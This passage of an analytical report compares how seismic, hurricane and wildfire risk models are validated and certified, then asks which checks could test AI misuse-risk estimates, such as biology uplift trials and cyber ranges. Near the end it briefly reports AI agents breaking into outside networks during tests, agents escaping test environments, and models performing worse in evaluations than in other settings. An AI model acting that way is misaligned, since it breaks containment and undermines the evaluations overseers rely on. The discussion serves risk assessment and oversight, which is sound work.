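Suppose an expert's best estimates for some area are a = 3 and b = 1, which means an earthquake above magnitude 3.75 about every 6 years and one above magnitude 7 every 10,000 years. If b could be as low as 0.8 with the same a, there would be one above magnitude 7 every 400 years, but also one above magnitude 3.75 every year, which the records of small earthquakes would rule out. If a is adjusted to fit those records, the estimate for magnitude 7 becomes one every 2,200 years. Asking about a and b separately can therefore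 produce a much wider range of earthquake rates than the expert believes is plausible.

Livermore interviewed its experts again in 1992 and 1993. This time it showed them the earthquake records and asked how many earthquakes they expected above two specific magnitudes. Their preferred values hardly changed, but their uncertainty fell sharply. The lower uncertainty and new ground-motion estimates together cut the estimated mean frequency of shaking above 0.2 g by a factor of 5 to 30 and moved Livermore's results closer to EPRI's. Uncertainty within the new study was still wide. At the Arkansas plant, the 85th percentile of the frequency of shaking above about 0.25 g was 80 times the 15th percentile.

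The gap between the studies was useful because it led people to look for flaws that neither team's review had removed. Closing much of the gap did not show that EPRI was right, because both teams were estimating the danger of large earthquakes in a region with only about 300 years of earthquake records.

### The SSHAC procedure

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then asked a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) for guidance on future studies. Robert Budnitz, formerly of the Lewis group, chaired it, and Allin Cornell, who devised PSHA, was a member. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that studies differed mainly because of procedure, not science, but acknowledged that there was still "no completely satisfactory explanation" for the whole gap between Livermore and EPRI.

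SSHAC defined four levels of study, with more expert involvement for more difficult issues. At the highest level, a facilitator leads a panel through workshops where members examine the same data and find out why they disagree. Each expert has to evaluate all the credible models instead of defending a favourite. The experts then estimate what the informed scientific community would conclude, which may differ from their own view. Outside reviewers follow the work as it happens so that they can object while changes are still possible.

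The facilitator can also reduce the weight of an extreme opinion that its holder cannot support. Budnitz and colleagues describe an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity could happen throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give that view a weight of 20 percent. If the expert agrees that only one specialist in a hundred shares it, 1 percent is fairer. In the earlier example, that change would reduce the mean from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000 a year.

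This is a sensible way to handle a careless or stubborn expert, but it means the study measures scientific opinion. If most of the community is wrong, even a well-run SSHAC study will reproduce the error. Before the Tohoku earthquake, a geologist who insisted on the evidence of old tsunami deposits might have looked like an outlier. SSHAC's rule would have protected that geologist only if the facilitator and the panel recognised the evidence as good.

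The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI later spent four years and $7 million on a single model of earthquake sources for the region, according to Power Magazine. It essentially replaced the models of the late 1980s. A shared model draws on more data and expertise than either side had alone, and regulators don't have to argue over which result to use. But without a second model, they lose the kind of comparison that exposed the problems in the Livermore study.

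### Models that agree and are all wrong

The spread between models can be a poor measure of uncertainty because the models may rely on the same data. Suppose three vendors estimate terrorism losses for the same downtown. Each calculates the damage differently, but all take the attack frequency from the same database, which contains one large attack in 100 years. The spread between their estimates reflects the differences in their damage calculations but not the uncertainty in the shared frequency.

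| Model | Attack frequency | Loss per attack | Average loss per year | If the true frequency is 1 in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 years | $400 million | $4 million | $16 million |
| B | 1 in 100 years | $500 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| C | 1 in 100 years | $600 million | $6 million | $24 million |

The three estimates of average annual loss, $4 million to $6 million, lie within 20 percent of their average, but this range reflects only the disagreement about damage. One attack in 100 years is consistent with a true frequency anywhere from once in 18 years to once in 4,000 years. With model B's damage figure, the average annual loss could therefore be anywhere from about $0.1 million to $28 million.

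Real hurricane models show a similar pattern. *Property Catastrophe Model Blending* (2014), a presentation for a Casualty Actuarial Society seminar, gives four models' estimates of Florida's 100-year loss on residential property. The estimates run from $47.5 billion to $62.1 billion and are all within 15 percent of their average. The upper limits of the models' 95 percent intervals run from $53 billion to $146 billion, so the models differed far more in their uncertainty than in their best estimates. Guy Carpenter thought the true loss could be between 60 and 190 percent of a model's estimate nationally, and between 25 and 430 percent locally, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Insurers should use multi-model approach to reduce catastrophe model uncertainty* (2011).

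Staff and customers can also make models more alike. Modellers read the same papers, consult the same specialists and move between companies. If an insurer asks a vendor why its model's result is so far from everyone else's, the vendor has a commercial reason to bring it closer. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) similarly argues that the spread of climate models most likely understates the real uncertainty, because research groups have shared methods and results for years.

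*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) measures the effect of shared parts directly, in a system that predicts a robot's motion with five models that share 89 percent of their parameters. In a small test, replacing them with five separately trained models improved the ratio of actual error to the spread of the predictions by a factor of two, but the spread was still not a reliable margin of error.

The spread between competing models is usually closer to a lower limit on the uncertainty than to an estimate of it. But it can also be too wide, as in the Livermore study, where a badly designed questionnaire exaggerated the experts' uncertainty. Adding a poor model to a good set would also widen the spread.

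### When averaging helps

Many practitioners are more optimistic about using several models. Guy Carpenter recommends it in most if not all cases because independent errors cancel. RMS's *A Weight on Your Mind* (2013) makes the same argument, citing climate scientists, who routinely combine models.

They have mathematics on their side. The squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error of the models in it, so an insurer who cannot tell which model is best does at least as well, by this measure, as one who picks a model at random. How much better depends on how the errors are related. If each model has an independent error of its own with standard deviation u, and all share an error with standard deviation c, the average of n models has a standard error of

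√(c² + u²/n).

If each model has an independent error u of 20 percent and the models share no error, averaging three of them reduces the error from 20 to 12 percent. If they also share an error of 40 percent, averaging three reduces the total error only from 45 to 42 percent, and averaging more models cannot reduce it below 40 percent.

*Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles* (2010) gives the variance of a multimodel average as the models' variance divided by their number. This assumes that the models behave like independent draws from a large population of possible models and that the average of that population equals the truth. The paper calls the second assumption "perhaps somewhat optimistic". Applied to the three invented terrorism models, the formula gives a standard error of about $0.5 million around an average of $5 million. If attacks happen once in 25 years and model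 B is right about damage, that average is $15 million too low, or about 30 standard errors.

Guy Carpenter accepts part of this objection, acknowledging that using several models cannot overcome the limits of the historical data, which it considers the main source of uncertainty. RMS says insurers should validate each model before blending it, and cites Calder and colleagues for the view that blending is most valid where disagreements are wide and legitimate. Even then, a blend needs testing on new events, as the combined earthquake forecasts for California showed.

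For terrorism insurance, these conditions give a stronger reason to average the vendors' damage estimates than their frequency estimates. The vendors calculate damage by different methods, so some of their errors should cancel. They all base their frequency estimates on records of the same attacks, so those errors are less likely to cancel.

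## How do insurance regulators approve models that events cannot fully test?

An insurer can adjust a catastrophe model or blend it with another when managing its own risk. But when it asks Florida to approve its home insurance rates, it must use hurricane loss estimates from a model that a state commission has accepted, and it may not adjust that model.

Hurricanes leave a much better record than terrorist attacks or reactor accidents, so Florida's reviewers can compare a model's results with actual losses. The record is still too short to test a model's estimates of the largest losses, so the commission has had to decide what else a vendor should prove.

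### Florida's commission

Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida in August 1992 as a Category 5 storm, the highest grade. It exposed severe weaknesses in how insurers modelled wind damage, according to Insurer Brain's *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology*. Florida's legislature created the commission in 1995. *Fla. Stat. 627.0628* describes it as a panel of experts that would resolve conflicts among actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance prices.

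The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology has twelve seats. Five go to officials and actuaries from state insurance and emergency bodies, one to an actuary who advises the state's hurricane reinsurance fund, and one to a structural engineer. Florida's chief financial officer appoints the other five: an insurance company actuary and university experts in insurance finance, statistics, computer systems and meteorology. These five serve only until that officer's term ends. All five seats were vacant in November 2025, according to the commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). The seven remaining members were just enough for a quorum but included no meteorologist or academic statistician.

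The commission therefore depends heavily on its professional team, eleven specialists who inspect each model in detail. They cover meteorology, statistics, building damage, actuarial science and computing.

### What a vendor has to show

The commission revises its standards every odd-numbered year. The current set, adopted on 28 October 2025, has 38 standards in six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability (how buildings respond to wind), actuarial, and computing. The table lists the requirements most relevant to validation.

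| Requirement | What the vendor has to show |
|---|---|
| Documented data | The source of the data, the curve fitted to each hurricane characteristic, and the years used to fit and to check it |
| Past losses | Unbiased estimates of losses in past hurricanes, using claims from more than two insurers |
| Average loss | A gap between the historical and modelled average annual loss that chance could reasonably explain |
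| Simulation error | A standard error below 2.5 percent of the estimated loss in each county |
| Sensitivity and uncertainty | Which inputs change the results most, and which contribute most to the uncertainty, when all of them vary together |
| Sensible behaviour | Lower losses for policies with higher deductibles, and no increase in losses for sturdier buildings |

For the sensitivity test, a new vendor, or one that has changed its model's wind calculations in a way that could affect the analysis, must simulate an imaginary hurricane moving due west across south Florida. It repeats the simulation with 100 random combinations of inputs, such as central pressure, size and forward speed, for each of three storm strengths. Changing one input at a time would miss interactions, since a storm that is both larger and stronger may do more damage than one would predict from each change separately.

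A vendor can meet the limit on simulation error much more easily, by simulating more years. As with simulated earthquakes, the extra years do not correct a wrong input, such as too low a frequency for Category 5 hurricanes.

Comparing a model with historical losses does test it, but with modest statistical power. The commission's reference record has 75 hurricane landfalls in Florida in 125 years, with none in 74 of those years. If the standard deviation of the loss per hurricane is twice the average loss, the historical average annual loss has a standard error of about 26 percent, so a model could be 50 percent above or below it and still be consistent with the record.

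There is less evidence for the worst storms. Three of the 75 landfalls were Category 5, which is consistent with a true rate from one every 14 years to one every 200 years. Vendors must still report losses for return periods of up to 10,000 years, far longer than a 125-year record can test.

### An audit, a closed meeting and a vote

Before the commission votes, the professional team visits the vendor's offices. In 2025 its visits to five of the six organisations under review lasted three or four days. The team examines data and code and has the vendor run the model in front of them. According to the commission, live runs prevent a vendor from recalibrating its model to produce the desired results. The team may react to a vendor's proposed correction but may not tell the vendor how to fix a problem.

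Vendors had refused to disclose trade secrets in public meetings because competitors could attend or read the transcript. A 2005 law allows the commission to discuss trade secrets in closed sessions. Staff clear the room of unauthorised people, and the vendor collects all notes and printed slides at the end. Commissioners must vote in public, by roll call, and a model must win a majority on every standard to pass. The vendor can appeal a rejection within 30 days. If the appeal fails, the vendor must wait for the next revision of the standards.

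The commission's *Models Currently Determined Acceptable under the 2023 Hurricane Standards* (2026) lists the latest approvals, made between 11 and 13 June 2025, for models from Cotality, Florida International University, Impact Forecasting, Karen Clark & Company (KCC), Moody's (which now owns RMS) and Verisk. These approvals expire on 1 November 2027. Vendors must apply by 1 November 2026 for review under the 2025 standards, and the commission expects to vote between May and July 2027.

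Each acceptance covers one exact version of a model and one exact version of the software that runs it. Moody's has 13 entries on the list because the commission has accepted the same model on successive versions of its software.

### What happens when reviewers find a mistake

The professional team reviewed Verisk's model on 24–27 March 2025 and returned on 3 April, according to the commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on that model. Under the commission's rules, the team makes an additional visit when a vendor could not fix a problem during the first one or finds a discrepancy afterwards. Verisk's model or its documentation therefore probably needed a correction before commissioners accepted the model in June.

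Vendors must also report errors they discover after approval. If correcting an error changes the expected loss in any ZIP code by more than 1 percent, the commission suspends its acceptance until it has reviewed the revised model. This threshold is strict for a model whose true error may be 50 percent, but it makes sense as a check on verification and honesty because it ensures that insurers use the model the commission examined.

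The commission has accepted many models, and every organisation on its list has an unbroken run of acceptances. Moody's and its predecessor RMS have passed under every set of standards since 1997, and Cotality (2025) advertised its 20th consecutive certification. These runs cannot establish whether the models are good or the test is easy, because vendors can correct problems before the vote or withdraw.

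### Checking models against Hurricane Ian

Hurricane Ian reached south-west Florida as a Category 4 storm on 28 September 2022. In the next round of model approvals, each vendor must compare its model's losses with insurers' actual losses from Ian and four other hurricanes, including Helene and Milton in 2024 where claims data are available. The model has to calculate the winds itself, so the comparison tests its wind and damage calculations together.

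Modellers also published estimates within about two weeks of Ian's landfall, before insurers had settled most claims. Verisk expected private insurers to pay between $42 billion and $57 billion, KCC about $63 billion, and RMS between $53 billion and $74 billion. The reinsurer Munich Re later put insured losses at about $60 billion. The modellers' estimates were close to Munich Re's figure, although that figure is also an estimate and the comparison covers only one storm.

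Even an exact match to the damage from Hurricane Ian would not test a model's estimate of how often such storms occur, because the modellers already knew Ian's path and strength when they estimated the damage.

A vendor can also adjust its model to match Hurricane Ian before showing the commission how well it reproduces the storm. Vendors have to disclose which years of data they used to fit each hurricane characteristic and which they used to check it, but the standard does not require the two sets of years to differ. The professional team can ask how a vendor used its claims data, which helps, but it has no storm reserved for testing the model.

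The approval cycle makes a better test possible, because each accepted version is fixed and on record. Vendors probably finished the versions accepted in June 2025 before they had many claims from Helene and Milton. Running those versions on the policies in force in 2024 would test them on data that vendors had not used to build them, as CSEP does with earthquake forecasts. The commission's standards instead call for comparisons using the new model, which vendors may already have fitted to those storms.

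### What "accurate" means in Florida

State law directs the commission to decide whether models are accurate or reliable but defines neither word. The commission has defined an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and added that accuracy "cannot necessarily mean" exact agreement with known facts. It defines a reliable model as one that gives statistically similar results in repeated use, without known bias.

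These definitions work for a regulator, who needs a rule that everyone can apply, but they make the finding partly circular. When the commission calls a model accurate, it means that the vendor documented its work and passed the required comparisons. A reader could easily think it means that the model predicts losses well.

Florida had accepted RMS's earlier hurricane models for years. In June 2011 it accepted version 11, which had redrawn the state's map of hurricane risk, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Many private insurers had left the coast and were selling only inland policies, and the new model undermined their reasons for doing so. RMS may well have improved its model, but Florida's approval process had accepted two quite different maps of risk for the same state.

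### A public model as an answer to secrecy

Homeowners have no access to the closed session in which a vendor explains the model behind their premiums. They can read the vendor's final application on the commission's website, but the vendor is allowed to keep secret its comparison of the model with claims from Citizens, the state-backed insurer. Comparisons with other companies' losses must be public, but the form does not name the companies, so the vendor has some choice about which to include.

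Florida also has a public hurricane model, built at Florida International University. Under *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*, insurers supply loss data for it, and the state insurance office can use it to review their rate requests. The same law required the model to be submitted to the commission for review by March 2007. It has met every set of the commission's standards since 2006, most recently as version 8.3.

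The public model gives regulators an estimate from a source that does not sell models. If an insurer's chosen model produces loss estimates 40 percent higher for the same houses, the regulator has good reason to ask why, though the public model may be too low. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence, because all the modellers work from much the same hurricane record.

### California's wildfire models

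California long required insurers to base the catastrophe part of their home insurance rates on average losses over at least 20 years. A 20-year record has only an 18 percent chance of including a 100-year fire season, so the average is usually too low. After such a season it is too high, because losses expected once in 100 years are averaged over only 20.

California changed its rules to allow wildfire models, and began accepting applications for review under its Pre-Application Required Information Determination procedure on 2 January 2025. An insurer can use a model in a rate request once the California Department of Insurance (2025) has completed its review. In return, insurers must commit to writing more policies in high-risk areas.

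The department's model adviser led the first review, which took about six months. The review of Verisk's model finished first, in July 2025, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the review of KCC's model finished about a week later. The department then completed its review of Moody's model.

Verisk, which has an interest in showing that the process was thorough, says that consumer advocates took part and that there was a public webinar. The department posted a letter confirming that it had completed its review of Verisk's model. Homeowners can learn much less from such a letter than from a public vote on 38 published standards.

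Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, objected that insurers would justify higher premiums with secret "black box" models that outsiders could not check. Its concern about secrecy is reasonable, but returning to the old method would give up accuracy for transparency, because that method was easier to inspect but estimated rare losses poorly. A public wildfire model could reduce this conflict, and state officials have begun planning one.

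The department also wanted insurers to return to areas they had left, so it had a reason to approve models promptly. Days after the review opened, fires destroyed thousands of homes around Los Angeles. The department later said it had remained "on time and on track" despite the fires. The fires could be used to test any model version that its vendor had finished before January 2025.

### States without reviewers, and terrorism

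Most states accept catastrophe models in rate requests without a body like Florida's. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organisation of state insurance regulators, has a modelling centre that offers regulators training and access to vendors' technical documents. The centre does not approve models, so even a small state's regulator must still judge them.

No insurance regulator appears to approve terrorism models the way Florida approves hurricane models. The Florida commission reviews only hurricane and flood models. A terrorism vendor could meet some of the commission's standards, such as those on documentation, code and sensitivity. Sunstone ignores how buildings are constructed, so a rule that sturdier buildings should generally suffer smaller losses would have raised questions about it.

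The same vendor could not meet the requirement to reproduce losses from several recent catastrophes. Regulators could approve the damage calculations but not the estimated frequency of attacks. But setting a premium requires both, and an insurer might present the partial approval as approval of the price.

### Is certification worth having?

Vendors of hurricane models have used Florida's approval in a similar way. Claims Journal (2013) quoted an employee of AIR, now part of Verisk, who thought that certification gave customers more confidence in using AIR's models for "all of their catastrophe risk management activities". The commission's letters cover only residential insurance rates in Florida, so they give no assurance to an insurer deciding how much reinsurance to buy for offices in Texas.

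Certification makes a radical model harder to get approved than a familiar one, even if the radical model is better, because every vendor has to match much the same historical record and explain any change from its last accepted version. Critics can also argue that this narrows the range of models, but the evidence that it has is weak. Commissioners review each model separately. They approved version 11 despite the controversy around it, and KCC and Impact Forecasting have joined the list of approved vendors since 2017.

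The best argument for certification is that it makes vendors do work that their customers could not demand individually. Few insurers could spend three days examining a vendor's confidential model with a team of meteorologists, engineers and programmers, as Florida's reviewers do. Like the peer review of nuclear risk assessments, this process is good at finding coding errors, undocumented choices and results that make no sense. It is much worse at catching a mistake that every vendor makes about how often great hurricanes occur.

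## Which tests of a model's parts could be used for AI hazard proxies?

Florida can compare a hurricane model with past storms, but analysts can test a model of AI risk only through its parts. Those parts are a proxy score, such as the result of a set of hacking exercises, and assumptions about how many people would misuse the system, how often each would try, how likely they are to complete each step of an attack, and how much damage a successful attack would do.

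Jackson and colleagues describe risk models of AI-assisted hacking that work this way, with experts judging how much a benchmark score should raise each quantity. Participants in their workshop did not agree on what would count as sufficient validation without outcomes to compare with. They did identify sensitivity checks on the whole model and experiments on some of its parts as partial substitutes.

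Sensitivity checks, which Florida also asks of hurricane modellers, show which inputs affect a model's result most. Suppose the number of attempts is uncertain by a factor of 10, the chance of success by a factor of 3, and the damage by a factor of 100. The highest estimate of harm is then 3,000 times the lowest. Measuring the chance of success perfectly would still leave a factor of 1,000, so that may not be the best experiment to fund. Sensitivity checks are easy to apply to AI because they need no outside data, but they cannot show whether the ranges are right, and ranges that are wrongly narrow will make the estimate look too certain.

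### A laboratory trial as a component test

The uplift trial is AI's closest equivalent to a pump test. It compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI system. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one so far on hands-on biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks were modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus not known to cause disease. Half had the internet, and the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

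The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

In a companion study, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group would succeed. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. This result is therefore strong evidence that 27 percent is too high an estimate for novices with these models and eight weeks to work.

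The trial gives much weaker evidence about the size of the uplift. Four people succeeded in the AI group and five in the control group. That split is about 30 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it multiplied the success rate by five, but only about 2.4 times as likely as if it doubled the rate. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, the trial would have needed about 350 people in each group.

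Whether the result is reassuring therefore depends on how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim of safety needs evidence that the effect lies within limits set in advance, not just a non-significant difference. It gives a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. The trial's interval excludes a fivefold increase but not a doubling, which would double the annual frequency of attacks calculated at the end of the chain.

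Other results from the trial weakly suggest some uplift. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group got that far. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated an uplift of 1.4 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished.

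Why people failed matters as much as how often they failed. Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials for the DNA task but only 12 completed it, which suggested that hands-on skill was the barrier. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reexamined the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several DNA fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41 percent.

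Bad advice from the AI models was therefore part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose correctly, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly the first time may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, a null result for one generation of models can mislead an analyst about the next.

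### Is the stand-in task a good stand-in?

Even a large trial tests a safe task in place of a dangerous one, and the choice of task can change the result. A researcher on the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, recalls that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In the laboratory trial, the gain was modest at most. These studies used different tasks and measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but an analyst with only the computer-based result would probably have overestimated the laboratory gain.

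Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing the proxies. Researchers would measure uplift on many pairs of tasks, rate how similar the tasks in each pair are, and find how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to predict uplift on the other. The proposed standard is inconsistent, because the main text requires a proxy to explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on related tasks, while the appendix allows a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6 percent. Researchers cannot ethically make the final comparison with a real weapon, so they must extrapolate from safe pairs. The National Research Council's problem of predicting a softball's fall from other balls is similar, except that the softball can be dropped to check the prediction.

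### Four steps or one skill

Trials of single steps do not measure how likely the steps are to succeed together. Common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several pumps, made reactor accidents more likely than they would have been if pumps failed independently. Similarly, a shared cause of success makes an attack more likely to succeed than if its steps succeeded independently.

Suppose an attack has four steps, a novice has a 30 percent chance of completing each, and AI help raises each chance to 50 percent. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack rises from 0.81 percent (0.3⁴) to 6.25 percent (0.5⁴), a factor of 7.7. But if one skill, such as careful planning, decides all four steps, anyone who passes one passes them all, and the chance rises only from 30 to 50 percent, a factor of 1.7.

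| How the steps are related | Success without AI | Success with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 6.3% | 7.7 times |
| One skill decides all four in a tenth of attempts | 3.7% | 10.6% | 2.8 times |
| One skill decides all four in every attempt | 30% | 50% | 1.7 times |

Assuming independence overstates how much AI multiplies the danger but understates the danger itself. If a single skill decides whether an attempt succeeds, AI adds 20 successes per 100 attempts, compared with about 5 under independence. An analyst who reports only the multiplier could therefore rank two AI systems in the wrong order.

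Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume their quantities are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. They note that a model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related, which they see as a reason to keep models small.

Software attacks are unusually well suited to this kind of testing because attempts cost little. Where an AI system can carry out every step alone, researchers can run the whole attack thousands of times on an isolated network and compare the completion rate with the product of the success rates for each step. Reactor engineers waited decades to collect a few hundred shared failures. Testing people would require a trial that records how each participant did on every step. The laboratory trial did this, but participants could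 not attempt some tasks until they had finished others, which makes it hard to separate the effect of skill from the effect of task order.

### Incidents as precursors

In 2026 AI developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These incidents involved some but not all of the steps to a serious harm, so they are precursors in the NRC's sense.

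To score an incident as the NRC does, an analyst would need the probability that the remaining defences would also have failed. Suppose an agent has entered an outside network. Serious damage follows if the agent then does something destructive and neither the developer nor the network's owner notices in time. If each of these three events has an independent 10 percent chance, the incident scores 1 in 1,000. If the developer and the owner would miss the activity for the same reason, perhaps because it looks like ordinary traffic, the incident scores 1 in 100. No equipment records exist for any of the three probabilities. Two groups of nuclear analysts had much better information about the Browns Ferry fire, and their estimates still differed about a hundredfold.

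The record of AI incidents is also incomplete. Jackson and colleagues write that near misses involving AI are not well documented, that reporting is selective, and that databases often omit the tools or capabilities involved. Nuclear power plant owners, by contrast, must report even unpublicized equipment failures, and the NRC knows how many reactor-years the reports cover. An analyst who knows of three AI break-ins, but not how many test runs produced them, cannot calculate a rate.

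Counting incidents without scoring them would be a better start. Suppose a developer's risk model predicts that agents will escape from a test environment once in 100,000 runs. The developer should then see about five escapes in 500,000 runs, and fifteen would be strong evidence against the risk model. This test needs only a prediction written down in advance and an honest count. It would show how well developers contain their own agents, but would reveal little about criminals who misuse AI models.

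### What a quiet record would need

A balanced rock that is still standing puts an upper limit on how strong past shaking could have been, because geologists can estimate how long it has been fragile and how easily it would fall. For AI, the rock's age corresponds to how long would-be attackers have had access to a model. The rock's fragility corresponds to the chance that, if the model helped as much as the analyst fears, someone would have attacked successfully and others would have recognised the model's role.

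Analysts sometimes know how long a model has been available. Developers announce release dates, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose files are public) can keep it indefinitely. But the period that can test a prediction can be much shorter than the time since release, because attacks take time to prepare. Suppose an analyst predicts one major AI-assisted attack every two years on average, and each takes a year to prepare. Eighteen months after release, attacks could have occurred only in the last six months. Even if her prediction is right, there is a 78 percent chance that none did.

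Fragility is harder to estimate because nobody knows how many people have attempted an attack. A year without one could mean that the AI model doesn't help attackers, that few people want to do harm, or that the police stopped those who tried. If nobody manages an attack with a strong model, that is some evidence about weaker models with similar safeguards, but no evidence about a stronger successor.

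Forecasts of the frequency of common harms, such as fraud and ordinary break-ins, could be checked within months. However, Jackson and colleagues warn that damage estimates vary widely between sources and that the usual databases of software flaws rarely record whether AI played a part. As attackers adopt AI routinely, records of attacks without it will also become scarce, and trials may then be the only way to measure the difference AI makes.

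### Simulated networks and small incidents

Simulated earthquakes are most credible where modellers can compare them with recordings they did not use for tuning. AI evaluators run similar simulations in cyber ranges, which are practice networks where an AI system attempts a realistic attack. Software should behave in a faithful copy of a network much as it does in the original, just as seismic waves obey the same laws in every earthquake. Simulated defenders are more like the fault rupture in an earthquake model, because someone has to write rules for their behaviour, and real defenders adapt during an attack.

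Evaluators could test a cyber range by rebuilding several documented break-ins, setting the defenders' rules beforehand, and checking whether simulated attackers get about as far as the real ones did. They should keep some cases back for a final test. Even if the results match, the tested AI system may not have shown all it can do, a problem that does not arise with earthquakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experiments have found AI models performing worse in evaluations than in other settings. Laboratory work has no simulation comparable to a cyber range.

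Some modellers also simulate the experts by asking AI models to estimate the probabilities in a risk model. The answers can correlate well with those of human experts, but nobody has shown that they are accurate in absolute terms. Jackson and colleagues also point out that this is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that the analyst is assessing.

Extrapolating from small incidents to catastrophes is the least promising check. For terrorism, it required many comparable events, a fairly stable rate, and reasons to think that small and large attacks came from the same process. If AI help lowered the exponent of a power law for attack sizes from 2.4 to 2.2, attacks at least 100 times the threshold size would become 2.5 times as common. An analyst would need about 200 incidents after the change to distinguish the two exponents with reasonable confidence. A curve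 fitted to online fraud also probably would not predict how often engineered pandemics occur.

### Evidence that expires

The main obstacle to all these checks is that models, users and defences change before enough data accumulate. Idaho National Laboratory can average fifteen years of pump records because pumps change slowly. During the eight-week laboratory trial, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, and Hong and colleagues gave participants access to both. By the time they published, six months after the trial ended, the models they had started with were no longer the best available. According to the METR post, in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles.

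Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using old trials to predict the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores, and running new trials mainly when the prediction crosses a threshold. This is sensible, but there are hardly any trials to learn from. Their review lists nine earlier evaluations of harmful tasks. Four gave no numerical result, and the other five reported uplift between 0.94 and 2.5 on different tasks, often with small or undisclosed samples.

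Benchmarks also become outdated. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks are no longer informative, although some harder ones still distinguish between models. A formula fitted to last year's scores would soon have little useful input.

An analyst could use the 2025 trial as prior evidence about later models, the way reactor analysts use other plants' records. She would have to decide how much weight to give 77 novices with 2025 models, and the trial's results don't settle that. Repeating a smaller trial with each generation of models, always including one group that uses the old model, would at least measure how quickly the evidence goes out of date.

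### Which checks transfer best?

Sensitivity checks transfer completely to AI hazard proxies, but they test only the model's internal behaviour. The other tests are listed below in rough order of how well AI researchers could supply what each one needs, with the best first.

| Check | What it needs | What AI researchers have |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of single steps | Safe stand-in tasks and enough participants | A few trials, most of them small |
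| Tests for shared causes | Results on every step and on the whole chain | Little so far, but cheap to collect for hacking |
| Simulation | Real cases that nobody used for tuning | Practice networks for hacking, nothing similar for biology |
| Precursors | Full reporting, a count of runs, and probabilities for the remaining defences | Some disclosed incidents |
| Quiet records | Length of access, number of attempts, and reliable detection | Release dates |
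| Extrapolation from small events | Hundreds of comparable incidents under stable conditions | Neither the incidents nor the stability |

The order could change. If developers had to report every escape and the number of runs, counting precursors would probably overtake simulation.

### Paths that nobody has listed

A sceptic can accept this ranking and still think the whole exercise is misguided. Fault trees work for reactors because engineers can list in advance most of the ways a reactor can fail. According to Jackson and colleagues, this is not true of advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended settings. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that most organisations do not systematically list even the ways people might misuse their systems. Missing scenarios, which worried critics of the early reactor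 studies, are therefore a bigger problem for AI.

Jackson and colleagues reply that risk models exist to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, not to predict perfectly. For example, the notebooks from the laboratory trial suggest that correcting the AI's advice about materials could matter more than the original analysis implied. This gives a developer a better idea of what to restrict first, even without an estimate of the total risk.

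I think the reply holds for decisions to withhold a system but not for decisions to release one. If an analyst has tested the listed paths and not overstated them, their total is a lower limit on the risk. If that limit is already unacceptable, a developer has good reason to withhold the system, whatever else is missing. But an acceptably low limit is not enough to justify a release, because the missing paths could still make the true risk too high.

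## Which forms of outside scrutiny could be used for AI risk estimates?

Outsiders need to see a risk model to check it for missing paths to harm and for mistakes in the paths it lists. Researchers have published several models of AI-assisted hacking, which has better records than most kinds of AI misuse. These models are detailed enough for outsiders to try the checks that nuclear regulators, seismologists and insurance commissioners use.

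### The models open to review

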